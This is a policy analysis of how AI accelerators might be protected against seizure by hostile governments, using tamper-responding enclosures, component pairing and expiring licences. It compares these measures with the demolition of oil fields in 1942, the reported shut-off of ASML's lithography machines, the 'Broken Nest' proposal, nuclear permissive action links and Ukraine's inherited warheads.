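A physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny accidental differences in a physical object, can remove the need for the battery. If that object is the mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting the mesh, even with the power off, changes the measurements so that the key can't be recovered. Deriving the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add sensors that react within milliseconds while the chip is running.

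An enclosure needs no message from the owner to react, but it reacts only to tampering, so a host government that kept the racks running as it found them would never trigger it. The chips would therefore still need expiring licences, and the enclosure would stop the government from removing the licence check.

Most proposals for such enclosures concern treaties and export controls, but Petrie and colleagues recommend that governments require tamper response on chips in places where an untrusted authority might seize them. They cite the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would rescind those rules.

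### Pairing the parts

A captor who cannot unlock a server might still take it apart and build a working one from the pieces. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. To prevent this kind of rebuilding, O'Gara and colleagues propose component pairing, in which the parts of a machine compare identity numbers at start-up and will not run with a part whose number does not match. As with the firmware check, the root of trust would have to make the comparison, so that a captor could not remove this step.

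Pairing would help most against an army that captured a damaged data centre and wanted to combine the surviving parts. It would also reduce the resale value of memory, boards and network cards, which a lock on the accelerator alone would not do. It would not affect transformers or cooling plant. It would make repairs harder for the owner, because a technician who replaced a failed part would need authorisation to pair the new one.

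### What banks already use

Tamper-responding enclosures have long been used in the hardware security modules that protect cryptographic keys for banks and other companies. The US government's FIPS 140 standard has four levels for such modules, and level 4 requires the strongest physical protection. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on sale in April 2025 had a level 4 rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM module.

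One of these products, the ENFORCER SRX1, is a whole server. *Private Machines*, a listing on HashiCorp's partner site, describes it as the first cloud-ready server with a level 4 certificate and claims that outsiders cannot get at the data "even with physical access and even when compelled". That is a vendor's claim, but the product suggests that an enclosure can hold more than a small card.

The makers publish little about how their defences work, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into the best current enclosures, and that the cost of opening each additional device is hard to estimate. An attacker with 100,000 chips to open would care most about that cost.

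A bank's module is also easier to make worthless to a thief, because its value lies in its keys and erasing them leaves only cheap electronics. An accelerator is valuable because of what its silicon can do, and erasing a key leaves the silicon intact. The level 4 certificates are therefore good evidence that an enclosure can protect secrets, but much weaker evidence that it can make a $30,000 chip worthless.

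### Heat, cables and repairs

An AI server is also much harder to enclose, because its heat has to escape through the enclosure. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware security research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to remove heat from a chip inside a protective enclosure. The protective layer could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The enclosure could instead surround the cooling plate too, with liquid flowing through pipes in the wall, although each hole would give an attacker a possible way in. A sealed loop of liquid could avoid the need for holes by passing its heat to a second loop outside. Cooling air could flow through metal-coated foam that leaves no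 straight path for a probe.

If each chip had its own enclosure, its links to neighbouring accelerators would run outside it, where a captor could read or alter the data. An H100 can send and receive 900 gigabytes a second over these links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. If the chip's memory were also outside the enclosure, encrypting the memory traffic would take another 11%. Dedicated circuits might do the encryption more efficiently.

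A bigger enclosure keeps more of the links between chips inside, and it is probably quicker to design because it does not have to fit one particular chip. But it makes repairs difficult, since opening it would set off the tamper response. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, an enclosure around an eight-chip server would have a 34% chance of containing a failure within a year, and one around a 72-chip rack would have a chance of over 97%. The owner could install spare chips and ignore the broken ones. That would suit Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, better than Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

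The size of the enclosures also affects how long an attacker would need to open them. A hundred thousand chips would need 100,000 single-chip enclosures, 12,500 server enclosures or about 1,400 rack enclosures. A team that could safely open one enclosure a week would need almost 2,000 years to open all the single-chip enclosures, but only about 27 years to open all the rack enclosures. A few dozen such teams could open all the rack enclosures in a year.

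False alarms would be expensive if the response destroyed the chips. If each of the 12,500 server enclosures averaged one false alarm every hundred years, the data centre would lose 125 servers a year, or about one every three days. At $30,000 per chip, that is $30 million a year, or about 4% of the chips' cost over four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate an added cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. A nearby missile strike could also shake or heat many enclosures at once, triggering the response and destroying servers that the missile had missed.

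### What exists in late 2026

Encryption between chips has made the most progress. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among its 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. The encryption protects customers' data and removes one obstacle to small enclosures, but it does not stop a captor from running their own programs on the rack.

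Enclosures for accelerators are further behind. A start-up called TamperSec is developing them, and in its recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The post advertised for engineers to design and prototype hardware, and no independent test of the product has come to light. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026), a paper on monitoring data entering and leaving AI clusters, still listed tamper-proof enclosures among "proposed solutions".

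An early flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. These readings can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but the prototype doesn't lock the chip. Embedded security blocks have been proposed but not built.

Demand for better protection is growing, mainly because AI companies want to keep their models from being stolen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for highly secure AI data centres, calls for accelerators that run only signed code and protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance for this reason anyway. But a company that only wants to protect its model weights can stop at erasing the keys, which would leave the chips usable by whoever seized them. The threat of model theft gives companies little reason to pay for the extra step of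 making the chips themselves unusable.

### How long it would take

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped flexHEG would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. They proposed a $10–100 million research programme, beginning with an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering and could be ready in one to three years. They suggested a separate project, perhaps led by governments with access to classified research, to develop enclosures that could resist a state attacking openly.

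Building the protection into new chips would take longer. One rough estimate is that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If one started at the end of 2026, the changeover would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's older estimate put the earliest date around 2032.

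The second part of that estimate relies on computing power growing very fast. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had the lock, unprotected chips would provide half of all computing power ten months after the launch, a quarter after 20 months and a sixteenth after 40. If the total doubled every two years instead, they would still provide a quarter after four years, unless owners retired them sooner.

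The stock of unprotected chips would also grow during the design work. At the same rate of growth, there would be about 12 times as much unprotected computing power after three years of design as at the start. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour methods that owners can add to chips they already have.

These worldwide figures matter more for a treaty than for defending against seizure. An owner who fears a takeover in one country can send the first locked chips there and keep the unlocked ones at home. The owner could therefore protect a particular site as soon as the first locked chips were available, perhaps one to four years after a manufacturer began work on them.

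But security blocks have to be part of the silicon, so the only physical protection for ordinary chips that data centres install in the meantime would be an enclosure added later. Petrie and Aarne think a retrofit could be ready in two to four years if it fitted existing machines easily, though an attacker might also find it easier to separate from the chip. Accelerators installed in Abu Dhabi at the end of 2026 would be at least halfway through their four-year life by then.

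## Oil fields in 1942 and chip factories in Taiwan

An owner without a lock can still wreck something before an enemy takes it. Retreating armies did this to two oil regions in 1942. By historians' rough estimates, Germany got almost nothing from the Soviet fields at Maikop, but Japan had most of the oil of the Netherlands East Indies, now Indonesia, flowing again about a year after it captured the first fields.

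### Maikop

Maikop is in the north-west Caucasus, near the Black Sea. Its fields produced 2.16 million tonnes of oil in 1938, according to *The truth about the captured Maykop oil*, an article on the military history website Military Review. The surrounding Krasnodar territory produced 2.24 million tonnes (about 45,000 barrels a day) in 1940, according to *旧ソ連の行政地域別石油生産高*, a Japanese university's table of Soviet oil output by region.

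Germany was running out of fuel. Hayward (2000), in *Too Little, Too Late*, records that Hitler told his generals in June 1942 that he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maikop and Grozny. Soviet troops had already wrecked much of what they left behind in Ukraine, and the German high command expected more sabotage, so it raised an oil brigade of 10,794 men, with 1,142 vehicles, to follow the combat troops and repair the wells.

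German tanks took the town of Maikop on 9 August 1942. By then Soviet engineers had poured cement down the wells and removed vital parts from the refineries. According to the official Soviet history, 755 wells were blown up. Twelve days after the town fell, a German inspector reported that only two wells were fit to develop. In September a German mining engineer, Gunter Schlicht, expected regular production to start in six months at the earliest. In November an impatient Hermann Göring, who ran the German economy, asked his experts whether they could drill out the plugs with "something like a gigantic corkscrew".

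*Oil & War* (Goralski and Freeburg, 2021; first published in 1987) gives the most detailed account of the repairs. The Soviets had destroyed even the small hand tools in the workshops. Guerrillas kept blowing up installations, and the area was not safe enough for even limited work until mid-October. The Germans had drilling rigs ready, but the railways could not deliver them. One supply train took 54 days to reach the Caucasus, a trip that had at first taken a week. In January 1943, 13 wells were producing 70 barrels a day, less than 0.2% of the pre-war output.

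German planners still hoped that output would reach 2,000 barrels a day in April and 26,000 in December, but the brigade received orders to leave on 18 January and Soviet troops were back by the end of the month.

Military Review disputes the usual story that the demolition crews left the Germans nothing. Drawing on files from the German military archive, the article lists usable wells across the region that could have produced about 1,744 tonnes a month, or some 420 barrels a day. It blames the failure mostly on the nearby front line and the guerrillas. The article has no named author, so its totals need some caution, but even they come to only about 1% of pre-war output. It also reports that the Soviets had restored production to only a fifth of the pre-war level by July 1944. By then they had held the fields for nearly 18 months with no front line nearby, which suggests the damage was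 a bigger obstacle than the article allows, though the retreating Germans may have added to it.

### The East Indies

The East Indies fields produced 180,000 barrels a day in 1940, four times as much as Maikop. Japan's planners also expected demolition and relied on surprise to limit it.

How much the defenders destroyed seems to have depended largely on how much warning they had. British and Dutch officials had decided weeks before the war not to defend northern Borneo, and crews there finished wrecking the oil equipment on 9 December 1941, six days before Japanese troops landed. In February 1942, Japanese paratroopers dropped on the oil centre of Palembang, on Sumatra, and one of its two big refineries survived with only minor damage.

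Goralski and Freeburg give these repair times:

- Pladjoe, at Palembang, was running again in three months, at times above its pre-war output.
- Balikpapan in Borneo and Pangkalanbrandan in Sumatra needed new pumps and instruments, and were processing limited amounts of crude oil by September 1942.
- Sungai Gerong, the other Palembang refinery, did not restart until January 1943.
- Lutong in northern Borneo took more than two years to rebuild.

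A year after the first captures, the region was producing 70% of its pre-war output. In 1943 it averaged 136,000 barrels a day, or 76% of the pre-war level. Japanese forces and others in the region used 96,000 barrels a day, and the rest went to Japan.

The Japanese managed this despite losing many skilled people. On 8 May 1942 an American submarine sank the *Taiyo Maru*, a liner carrying specialists to the captured oil fields, and 780 of them drowned. Britain's official historian of the war against Japan judged that this "seriously delayed" the work. Japan replaced them by sending 4,000 oil workers south that year, which cut its own oil industry's workforce by 70%.

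### Why Japan did better

| | Maikop | East Indies |
|---|---|---|
| Output before capture | About 45,000 barrels a day | 180,000 barrels a day |
| Damage | Nearly all the main wells blocked, refineries wrecked | Mostly slight, severe in a few places |
| Output in the first year | 70 barrels a day after five months | About 126,000 barrels a day after a year |
| Later output | About 20% of the pre-war level in July 1944, under Soviet control | 76% of the 1940 level in 1943 |
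| How long the captor held it | Under six months | More than three years in most places |

The two refineries at Palembang show most clearly how much thorough demolition matters. They had the same captor, port and supply of engineers, but the one with minor damage restarted in three months, while the one the defenders had wrecked more thoroughly took about eleven.

Equipment mattered more than the number of men. Germany's oil brigade was more than twice as large as the group of oil workers Japan sent south, but it waited months for rigs that were stuck on the railways. Despite the threat from submarines, Japan controlled the sea routes to its captured fields in 1942, so it could bring in what its engineers asked for.

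The Germans also had much less time, with only about three months between the first safe working conditions at Maikop and the order to leave. But a longer stay would probably not have produced results like Japan's. The German forecast of 26,000 barrels a day by the end of 1943 was about three times what the Soviets themselves achieved by the following July.

Even an intact field at Maikop would have supplied little oil to factories and armies outside the region. Hayward cites a German report from March 1941 that estimated only 10,000 tonnes of oil a month, about 5% of Maikop's prewar output, could travel overland from the Caucasus to Germany. Germany could not ship the oil by sea while the Soviet fleet controlled the Black Sea. Japan had a similar weakness, and American submarines and aircraft eventually cut off most of its oil by sinking the tankers.

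Demolition reduced what Japan and Germany got from the oil fields they captured, but the prospect of it did not stop either from attacking. Both were desperate for oil and thought they could repair the damage. Japan was largely right, but Germany discovered that it was wrong only after it had sent an army into the Caucasus. A chip lock would likewise fail to deter an attacker who wrongly believed that his engineers could break it.

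An attacker who gives up on capturing something may destroy it instead. Hitler ordered the air force to bomb the main Caucasus oil fields in October 1942, when he accepted that his troops would probably not reach them before winter.

Oil is an imperfect comparison for AI chips because the oil stays in the ground after demolition crews wreck the wells, and a captor with enough rigs can drill again. A smashed AI chip is useful only as scrap. A chip factory is a closer comparison, because its value lies in machines that very few people know how to make or repair.

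### The machines in Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's accelerators. It prints their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) describes TSMC as ASML's biggest customer for these machines. Export controls prevent ASML from selling them to China, but China would gain them if its army captured TSMC's factories.

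On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan. American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). When the Dutch government discussed this with ASML, the company reassured officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion, according to the Bangkok Post's version of the story, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

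Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. The claim is plausible, since ASML already services the machines and updates their software. But nobody has publicly explained how the shut-off works, whether anyone has tested it on a working factory, or what it would take to undo. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than the oil figures, which record what happened.

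If the shut-off depends on a message from the Netherlands, it is a kill command, with the usual weakness that the message may not arrive. Taiwan's links to the outside world run mostly through undersea cables, which China could cut at the start of an invasion. TSMC's staff might be able to disable the machines on site, but they would have to act in time, perhaps with soldiers already outside. The Dutch garrison at Balikpapan wrecked the oil installations there despite Japanese threats of reprisals, but civilian engineers might not be as brave.

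The factories' dependence on their suppliers is a separate form of protection. In a 2022 interview with CNN, TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and help with diagnosing faults. He did not mention a switch. EUV machines also need regular servicing, and ASML's engineers are the ones who know how to do it.

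This dependence works much like an expiring licence, but without a fixed expiry date. A captor could use up the stock of spare parts, then strip some machines to keep others running. If half the machines supplied parts for the other half, the factory might still make a useful number of chips for a while. TSMC also has older lithography machines of a type that Chinese companies already own and know how to run.

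A captor might also learn to do without the supplier. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet made a working chip. Captured machines would be very useful to such a team even if a remote shut-off or a lack of spare parts kept them from ever running again, because engineers could take them apart and study them.

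A captor's need for the supplier protects AI chips much less than it protects chip factories. An accelerator has hardly any moving parts and can run for years without a visit from Nvidia's engineers. The captor would lose access to software updates and replacements for failed chips, but most of the cluster would keep working. A lock would have to make the chips dependent on their supplier, as EUV machines already are.

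### The "Broken Nest" proposal

Two American scholars, McKinney and Harris (2021), proposed a more drastic plan in which Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip industry if China invaded. Their article, *Broken Nest*, appeared in the US Army War College's quarterly. Its title comes from a Chinese proverb, a rhetorical question about how any eggs could stay whole beneath a broken nest (quoted from the article in Hot Air's *Army War College suggests 'Broken Nest' strategy for deterring a Chinese invasion*, 2022).

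McKinney and Harris argue that if the United States can no longer stop an invasion by force, it should convince China's leaders that conquering Taiwan would leave them worse off than leaving it alone. The best-known part of their plan is the threat to TSMC's factories. They also suggest evacuating the engineers who run the factories, so that China could not simply rebuild them.

The plan combines denial with punishment. Destroying the factories would make Taiwan less valuable to a conqueror. It would also hurt China's existing economy, because Chinese manufacturers buy chips from TSMC. The threat does not depend on American willingness to fight, which McKinney and Harris see as its main advantage over threatening a war between great powers.

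Losing Taiwan's chip factories would probably punish China less now than in 2021, because American export controls have since cut Chinese companies off from many of the advanced chips that TSMC could make for them. The same controls make the factories more attractive to capture, which strengthens the case for denying them to an invader.

Beijing might not believe the threat. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argues that a deterrent depends both on how severe the threatened harm is and on how likely the other side thinks it is. Once an invasion had begun, a Taiwanese government would have little reason to carry out the threat, because deterrence would already have failed and the government would be destroying its most important industry when it most needed money and allies. McKinney and Harris recognise the problem and suggest an automatic mechanism that an invasion would set off.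 This would be a dead-man design for a whole industry, and a false alarm could be catastrophic.

Taiwanese officials have made the threat to destroy the chip factories harder to believe by publicly rejecting the idea. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that there was no need to destroy TSMC, because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. In May 2023, after an American congressman mentioned the idea of blowing up the factories, defence minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate it.

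Another objection is that losing TSMC would harm Taiwan and its friends. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that the loss would weaken Taiwan's defence during the war, because the armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. It would also remove the "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan is thought to have because other countries need its chips. The article favours a chip embargo against China, which could do some of the same economic damage and leave the factories standing. McKinney and Harris answer that even this loss would be less devastating for the Taiwanese than a great-power war fought on and around their island.

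That answer works only if the threat prevents the invasion. If China invaded anyway and the United States came to Taiwan's aid, the Taiwanese could suffer both the war and the loss of their main industry.

The hardest objection to overcome seems to be that China may not want Taiwan for its factories. The People's Republic has claimed the island since 1949, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. Defense Priorities notes that China's leaders value Taiwan highly, and quotes the analyst Mike Sweeney, who describes a battle over it as "a fight over the core conception of modern China's soul".

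Suppose, with invented figures, that Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing and its chip factories account for 20 of that. If Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Taiwan would destroy them, the threat lowers the island's expected value only to 94. Even a completely believable threat would lower it only to 80, not counting any damage to the rest of China's economy. A lock would remove a much larger share of a data centre's value to someone who seized it, because most of that value is probably in the computing.

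### Destroying or disabling

A captor can't talk, bribe or hack his way out of destruction, but the owner can't undo it either and has to repair the damage if he recovers the site. The Soviets had to do this at Maikop, where they retook the fields less than six months after losing them. Oil output in the whole North Caucasus, including Grozny, did not exceed its 1940 level until 1949, according to another Japanese table of Soviet output, *旧ソ連アジア部の地域別石油生産動向*. Not all of that delay came from the demolitions, but it gives some idea of how long an oil region can take to recover from a war.

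A chip factory might take at least as long to replace. TSMC's first modern factory in Arizona took nearly four years to go from the start of construction to volume production, in peacetime and with every supplier available. If Taiwan destroyed its factories on the first day of an invasion and then repelled the invasion, the world would be short of advanced chips for years.

Disabled machines could, at least in principle, be back in use much sooner than destroyed ones. An owner would therefore be more willing to disable them early, when it is still unclear whether an attack is real. An attacker would also have more reason to believe a threat to disable them, because the owner would lose much less by carrying it out.

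But the captor may be able to reverse the shut-off as well. His engineers might replace the control computers or find a flaw in the software. He could also pressure whoever can switch the machines back on. After a conquest of Taiwan, car makers, phone companies and governments worldwide would want chips, and some of them would urge ASML to restart the machines. A captor who expected this could wait. With AI chips, destroying the keys that sign usage licences would rule out a deal to reactivate them, but it would also make the lock nearly as final as demolition.

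Whether threatening to destroy a prize deters an attacker better than threatening to disable it depends on how likely he thinks the owner is to carry out each threat, and on whether he thinks he could repair a disabled prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to him. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner would destroy it, so that threat lowers its expected value to 70. He is 90% sure that the owner would disable it, but thinks he would have a 50% chance of repairing it, so that threat lowers the expected value by 45, to 55. If he had more confidence in his engineers and put the chance of repair at 80%, the threat to disable would lower the value by only 18, and the threat to destroy would deter him more.

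The owner should ideally be able to reverse the disabling, while the captor cannot. Soviet engineers did a crude version of this when they removed parts from the refineries. Anyone who had carried the parts to safety could have put them back later, while the Germans had to make or find replacements. But a good workshop can copy a pump, and the Japanese got Balikpapan running with new ones. A chip's usage licence can also be withheld, but the captor cannot make a replacement, because only the holder of the private key can sign one. The captor would have to bypass the circuit that checks for the licence.

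## Nuclear warheads with coded locks

Since the 1960s, the United States has used coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) to stop anyone who captures its nuclear warheads from using them. The lock is inside the warhead, which cannot explode until someone enters the right code. The troops guarding the warhead do not normally have that code. There is no public record of anyone capturing a warhead with such a lock, so the evidence that the lock would work comes mainly from the people responsible for it. More is known about how a country behaves when it has warheads it cannot use, because Ukraine was left in 1991 with thousands of Soviet warheads whose launch Moscow controlled.

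### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

In the early 1960s the US kept thousands of nuclear weapons in allied countries, some of them for allied forces to use in a war. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist, describes how loosely it guarded them in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. American inspectors found a German or Turkish aircraft on a runway, loaded with live nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked how he would stop an unauthorised takeoff, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

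Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the locks guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies, and that allies were the original concern. Declassified papers support this. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes such papers, American officials wanted the locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon", and President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to install the locks. A post on a cryptography mailing list, *When your security is too secure*, adds the fear that Warsaw Pact troops would overrun a base before anyone could use or evacuate its weapons.

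Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Anderson presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy signed it on 6 June 1962, four months before the crisis. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a list of four possible aims for the locks:

1. Stop a psychotic individual from using a weapon.
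2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make weapons unusable if an organised group or a foreign power seized them by force.

Wiesner put these aims in order of technical difficulty, and he considered seizure the hardest problem. He told Kennedy that no lock could fully solve it until engineers had found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Anderson infers from the list that a deranged officer was the main worry, but an order based on difficulty does not show which danger worried Wiesner most.

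The White House expected to fit all the NATO weapons with coded locks by August 1964 for about $23 million. Anderson puts the number of weapons at 7,000, so each lock would have cost about $3,300, or roughly $35,000 in today's money. That adds little to the price of a warhead, but it would more than double the price of an H100.

In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), but the work took far longer than planned. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the tactical weapons still had no PAL and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them.

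Some of the resistance came from the American military. Anderson cites a claim by Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused PALs with a separate system of use controls. If Blair is right about the zeros, the officers made one of their own safeguards useless because they feared it would get in their way. Data-centre operators who found usage licences a nuisance might be tempted to undermine them in a similar way.

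### What the locks do

The technical details are still secret, but open sources describe four main functions.

The first locks used codes of three or four digits. Two people could each hold half of a four-digit code, so that neither could arm the weapon alone. At ten seconds per attempt, a thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Later PALs take six or twelve digits, and trying every twelve-digit code at the same speed would take more than 300,000 years.

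The lock disables the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes. If the limit were ten, for example, a thief guessing a six-digit code would have a one in 100,000 chance of unlocking it.

Sensors also detect attempts to get round the lock. Early PALs were fairly easy to bypass because they were attached to the weapon's wiring, so designers buried later ones deep inside. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Some weapons also have a protective skin, and piercing it causes damage that makes a nuclear explosion impossible.

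Some PALs also accept a command that disables the weapon without a nuclear explosion. Anderson describes several methods, which vary with the type of weapon. Gas can deform the plutonium core and change it chemically, or small explosive charges can wreck other essential parts. The command can also set off the weapon's conventional explosive unevenly, which scatters the plutonium. After the less destructive methods, the owner can send the weapon back to the factory for repair.

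Anderson quotes the designers' standard that a thief who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate it without the code. A 1987 book reported that experts believed the newest PALs met this standard, but the tests behind that belief are secret.

The designers took great care. In tests of a device that controlled the weapons from airborne command posts, chip fragments 1 millimetre across survived the explosion meant to destroy the device's secrets. Programmers then stored each key in two parts more than a millimetre apart, so that no fragment of that size could hold a whole key.

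Anderson also explains why the warheads could not all have the same code. Technicians who opened a bomb to change its battery might learn the code and could then unlock all the others. But the president had to be able to release many weapons with a single order. The solution was to derive each weapon's code from a master code by a method that nobody could reverse. American systems now do this with public-key cryptography, the same kind of mathematics that protects usage licences.

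Like expiring licences, the locks depend on working communications. Wiesner noted that a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive. He suggested that in an emergency commanders could give the codes to the American custodians on the spot, though that would remove much of the protection. The US Navy avoided the problem by leaving PALs off the weapons on its submarines, which are hard to reach by radio and hard to capture.

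### Ukraine's inheritance

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, more than 4,500 of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, making up the world's third-largest arsenal. The standard history of what happened to them is *Inheriting the Bomb* by Mariana Budjeryn, a Harvard researcher. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues discuss the book in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), and Budjeryn replies to them and corrects some of the book's details.

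About 1,900 of the warheads were strategic, for use on 176 long-range missiles and 44 bombers. Budjeryn explains that only the Russian president could order their launch. He had a briefcase that needed a physical key and a six-digit code to activate the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked his specialists for a button that would block a launch, but they could not make one. He relied instead on a spoken code that he shared with the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine, so his veto depended on the general's loyalty.

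Ukraine did, however, have physical custody of the warheads in storage. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow controlled the main storage sites, but Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, disagreed. Budjeryn now accepts that Ukrainian forces ran the sites from 1992. Ukraine therefore held weapons that it could guard, move or take apart, but could not fire. A government that took over a data centre full of locked chips would be in a similar position, although Ukraine inherited its warheads rather than seizing them.

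The remaining 2,600 or so were tactical weapons, such as short-range missiles and artillery shells, and it is unclear whether they had coded locks. Budjeryn's book said that they did. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian nuclear historian, points out that the Russian general in charge of warheads from 1992 later wrote that not all of Russia's own forces had such locks until 1993. She thinks the weapons in Ukraine probably had none, or that Moscow could not be sure they did.

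Russia had removed all the tactical weapons from Ukraine by May 1992. When Kravchuk suspended the transfers that February, Russian officials threatened that any weapons left in Ukraine might "be destroyed at their current locations". Ukraine's defence ministry, still under strong Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the consent of the country's civilian leaders. A former Ukrainian officer told RFE/RL that soldiers did as their commanders said. Moscow could still give orders to many of the people guarding these weapons, which protected them much better than a lock would have.

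### How long it would have taken to gain control

The only estimate in months comes from senior Russian officers, who told TIME that Ukraine was trying hard to break the codes, especially those for 500 air-launched cruise missiles and bombs, and would need six months to a year. The officers may have known the system better than anyone else, but they had a reason to make the danger sound urgent, because Moscow wanted other countries to press Ukraine to give up the weapons.

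Western experts were vaguer. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center said that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked "in a relatively short time". A master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Ukraine: Independent Nuclear Weapons Capability Rising*, went further and wrongly predicted that the country would build its own nuclear force around its 46 SS-24 missiles.

These judgements differ partly because they concern different tasks. The Russian officers were talking about breaking codes. The Harvard paper also covered other missing elements of a weapons programme. Developing the ability to keep an arsenal working for decades would have taken much longer, because Ukraine could not enrich uranium or produce plutonium for new warheads. Its plans for an enrichment plant never got beyond a feasibility study.

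Ukraine also had advantages that few captors of AI chips would have. Its factories had built most of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, including the SS-24. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the launch codes were in the underground command centres of the missile army in Ukraine, although only Moscow could authorise their use. Emirati engineers would have neither the designs of Nvidia's chips nor the authority's signing key, though a captor of TSMC's factories in Taiwan might have the designs.

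Nobody knows which estimate was right, and it is unclear whether Ukraine even tried to break the locks. The Belfer Center mentions reports of such attempts, but the historian Robin Möser writes that the country never tried to acquire operational control.

### Why Ukraine gave them up

Budjeryn argues that even if the tactical weapons had no locks, this would probably have made little difference to whether Ukraine kept nuclear weapons. Ukraine would still have had to maintain and eventually replace the weapons, and it had no money to build the necessary plants. Its economy was entering years of severe decline.

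Ukraine also faced diplomatic pressure to give up the warheads. The United States and Russia both wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union. If Ukraine had refused, it would have risked isolation and the loss of Western aid and loans. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge under such pressure.

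Moscow's control over the weapons also made some Ukrainians want to get rid of them. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* reports that the independence movement did not think Ukraine could be fully sovereign while it hosted weapons that Moscow commanded. Host governments may object to locked AI chips for the same reason.

Budjeryn is probably right that the locks were not decisive, but they must have had some effect. Without them, Ukraine would have had usable strategic weapons from its first day of independence, and giving them up would have been harder. Because Moscow kept control, Ukraine would have needed money and months, perhaps longer, to get a working deterrent. That delay gave the United States and Russia time to negotiate.

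The warheads were valuable to Ukraine even though it could not fire them. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in parliament, believed that even unusable weapons made the country safer than having none. Ukraine could also bargain with them. Under an agreement in January 1994, Russia promised Ukraine reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the strategic warheads, and the US promised to pay for dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine also received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the US. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

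A government holding locked AI chips could bargain in much the same way. The owner would want them back and might pay or make concessions in another dispute. A lock offers little protection against ransom because it limits the seizer's use of the chips without reducing their value to the owner.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Nuclear warheads | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands | Millions |
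| Normal condition | Locked and idle | Running day and night |
| When the owner needs permission | Almost never | Every few hours, days or weeks |
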